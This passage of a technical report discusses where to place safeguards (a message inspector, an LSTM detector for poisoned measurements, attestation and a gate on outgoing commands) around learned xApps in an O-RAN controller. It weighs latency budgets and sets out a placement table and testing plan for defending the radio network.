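| 100 ms | about 670 | about 200 |
| 10 ms | about 67 | about 20 |

Beyond the limit in the middle column, the detector would receive records faster than it can process them. The right-hand column is closer to a practical limit. At about 200 users, the detector alone would use up the 30 ms latency budget for all inline safeguards in the invented 100 ms loop from earlier.

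A faster computer would raise all these numbers, and the team's server used a processor model from 2013. A simpler network would also help. Alimohammadi and colleagues tested a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole sequence and takes about 0.05 ms per record. It would need 25 ms for 500 users, and the inspector's slowest time of 5.9 ms would bring the total to 30.9 ms, just over the budget. The convolutional network also raised more false alarms than the LSTM. Splitting the users between several copies of the detector looks like a better solution, provided the server has spare processor cores.

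### The bypass for urgent xApps

The framework lets very time-sensitive xApps skip the poisoning detector and read the raw measurements. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that most xApps can tolerate the detector's delay, since reports normally arrive once a second. They think faster data matters mainly for xApps that work with rapid control inside the base station, such as scheduling, and that the delay could make those xApps miss their deadlines. The operator decides which xApps may skip the detector.

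The argument about timing is sound, but it leaves the fastest loops acting on unchecked data, and these loops can make the most bad decisions before anyone reacts. For them, the detector is at best a side-car. With 500 users, its alarm would come about 77 ms after the report, and a 10 ms loop could have made seven decisions by then.

An xApp that can't wait for the LSTM still has time for a quick range check, which rejects impossible values and limits how much a reading may change from one report to the next. The check would miss an attacker who stays within the limits, but it would bound how far each false report could move the controller. The operator could also give xApps that bypass the LSTM less authority, for example by allowing them to make only small changes to a service's share of capacity.

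### Nothing checks the outgoing commands

All three safeguards examine either the inputs to a decision or the program that makes it, but none examines the resulting command. If an untampered xApp receives accurate measurements and still issues a command to move 200 phones into a full cell, the framework will not stop it.

This gap extends beyond one framework. Al-Eryani reviewed O-RAN's security work and found that it checks whether a component is authentic, authorised and intact, but not whether its action suits the current state of the network. An authorised xApp can keep sending commands that are permitted but harmful.

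The bounds check in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* would fill part of the gap. The paper describes this check as weaker than its full validation procedure, but the check would still stop an obviously excessive command, whether the cause was a false measurement, altered code or an ordinary model error.

### A placement decision for this controller

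Suppose the RIC serves 500 users and runs two learned xApps. One chooses handovers once a second. The other divides radio capacity between services every 100 ms, with 30 ms available for inline safeguards. If either xApp has to stop, the base stations use their old signal-strength rule for handovers and fixed shares for capacity.

| Safeguard | Handovers, every 1 s | Capacity, every 100 ms | If it gives no verdict |
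|---|---|---|---|
| Message inspector | Inline | Inline | Discard the message, and switch to the fallback if reports stop |
| Range check on measurements | Inline | Inline | Keep the last accepted value briefly, then switch to the fallback |
| Poisoning detector | Inline, with a 100 ms limit | Side-car | Handovers: use checked records up to 2 s old, then the fallback. Capacity: allow only small changes |
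| Attestation | Side-car, about once a second at irregular times | The same | After two missing answers, revoke the xApp's rights and switch to the fallback |
| Gate on outgoing commands | Inline | Inline | Don't send the command |
| Outcome monitor using core-network traffic | Side-car | Side-car | Alert staff, and allow only small changes until it is working again |

The operator should build the gate first, because it limits the damage from all three kinds of attack and from the model's own errors. For handovers, it would reject a second move of the same phone within two seconds and cap the number of phones entering each cell. For capacity, it would enforce a minimum and maximum share for each service and limit the size of each change.

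The poisoning detector is the only safeguard whose position differs between the two xApps. It needs about 77 ms for 500 users, which fits within the handover loop's latency budget but not the capacity loop's. As a side-car for the capacity xApp, it would be busy for about 74 ms of every 100 ms, and the handover xApp could use the same checked records. At around 1,000 users, the detector would take roughly 150 ms per batch, so the operator would need a longer time limit for handovers and a second copy of the detector for the capacity xApp.

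Before the detector is allowed to drop records, it should run for several weeks on a copy of the measurements from busy cells so the team can measure how often real radio noise causes false alarms. The team should also attack it on a testbed by multiplying true readings by a constant and by changing them slowly. The important test for attestation is to alter the xApp right after a check, count the commands it sends before the RIC revokes its rights, and confirm that the gate keeps those commands within limits.
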